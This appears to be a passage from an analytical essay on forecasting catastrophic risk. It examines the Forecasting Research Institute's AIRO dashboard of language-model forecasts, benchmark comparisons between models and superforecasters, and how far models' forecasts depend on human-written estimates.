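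Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy leaves their individual forecasts unchanged, but it requires clear differences in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, which justifies roughly equal weights. The choice of average then affects the combined forecast more than the weights do. The ordinary mean of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 1.7%, whereas the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.1%. Giving the experts 60% of the weight instead of 50% raises the ordinary mean only to 2.0%.

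### Forecasts by language models

Language models can answer the same question hundreds of times and repeat the process the next day. On 11 September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts.

AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on an index of general AI capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model forecasts separately, and the dashboard shows the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two. AIRO uses the usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe.

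| By the end of | AI-caused catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months from the forecast | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These numbers imply that the yearly risk will rise and then fall. The probability in the AI column rises by 0.01 percentage points in the first year, by about 0.28 a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.13 a year after that. LEAP's experts gave lower probabilities on a similar question, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

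The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle two average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. Changing which models are included could therefore change the headline number without any new evidence.

AIRO also has the models forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. When each model assumed that the best score on the capability index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The dashboard also covers smaller harms, but either deaths or damage can meet the threshold (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage), so these forecasts don't cover deaths alone.

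### Are the models as good as superforecasters?

The case for listening to them rests largely on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting by language models. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

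In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to one side would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore gives no reason to think their accuracy differs, but it could have missed a real difference.

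The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company says the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

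A newer comparison on Metaculus, in which people and bots forecast on the same questions, had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had beaten the bot team by about 20 points per question.

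The models therefore seem to be close to good human forecasters on the questions in these tests. Most of those questions resolve soon. All 297 in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, for example, were due to resolve between January and May. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists long-term forecasting among the abilities that models have yet to demonstrate.

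Two other items on that list matter for AIRO, AI progress and conditional forecasts. Both models and people have underestimated AI progress. Conditional forecasts include the risk if AI capability grows faster than expected, and in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because the model raises all its AI forecasts without working out what would follow.

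The institute's researchers are trying to measure this skill with Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision, play it out many times and compare the results with the model's forecast. Unlike history, the game lets them count how often each outcome follows a choice. This is a sensible test of conditional reasoning, although a model could do well at a game with fixed rules and still misjudge a government or an AI company.

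### Why agreement with people proves little

Language models learn from human writing, including surveys, blog posts and arguments about AI risk. A model whose forecast is close to the experts' may have reached it by analysis or by repeating what experts have written. AIRO's higher probabilities don't show that the models' forecasts are independent of human writing either, because the models could have drawn more heavily on worried authors. Companies also train their models in how to discuss AI, which could unintentionally shift the forecasts.

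Models rely heavily on human forecasts even in ForecastBench, where the events are new. The benchmark gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, calculates that copying this price would score 70.9 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price, which is worse than copying it, and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

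Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough settled market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it's reasonable to test them separately, and in those tests each added information beyond the price. Both had seen the price, so neither's forecasts were independent of it.

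Shared sources also limit what an ensemble can do. If n forecasts have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models is 0.8, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding a hundred more like them would raise that only to 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe, but the models come from only two companies and were presumably trained on much of the same material.

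Researchers could check part of this dependence by running AIRO's questions twice, once with the published human estimates in the prompt and once with searches that exclude them. The second run would still reflect what the models learned in training. Astral Codex Ten describes a more ambitious experiment, in which a model with no knowledge of modern events tries to forecast them. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1990, for example, and score its thirty-year forecasts immediately. This would give them a long-range record on wars, technologies and economic growth, but not on human extinction, which has never happened.
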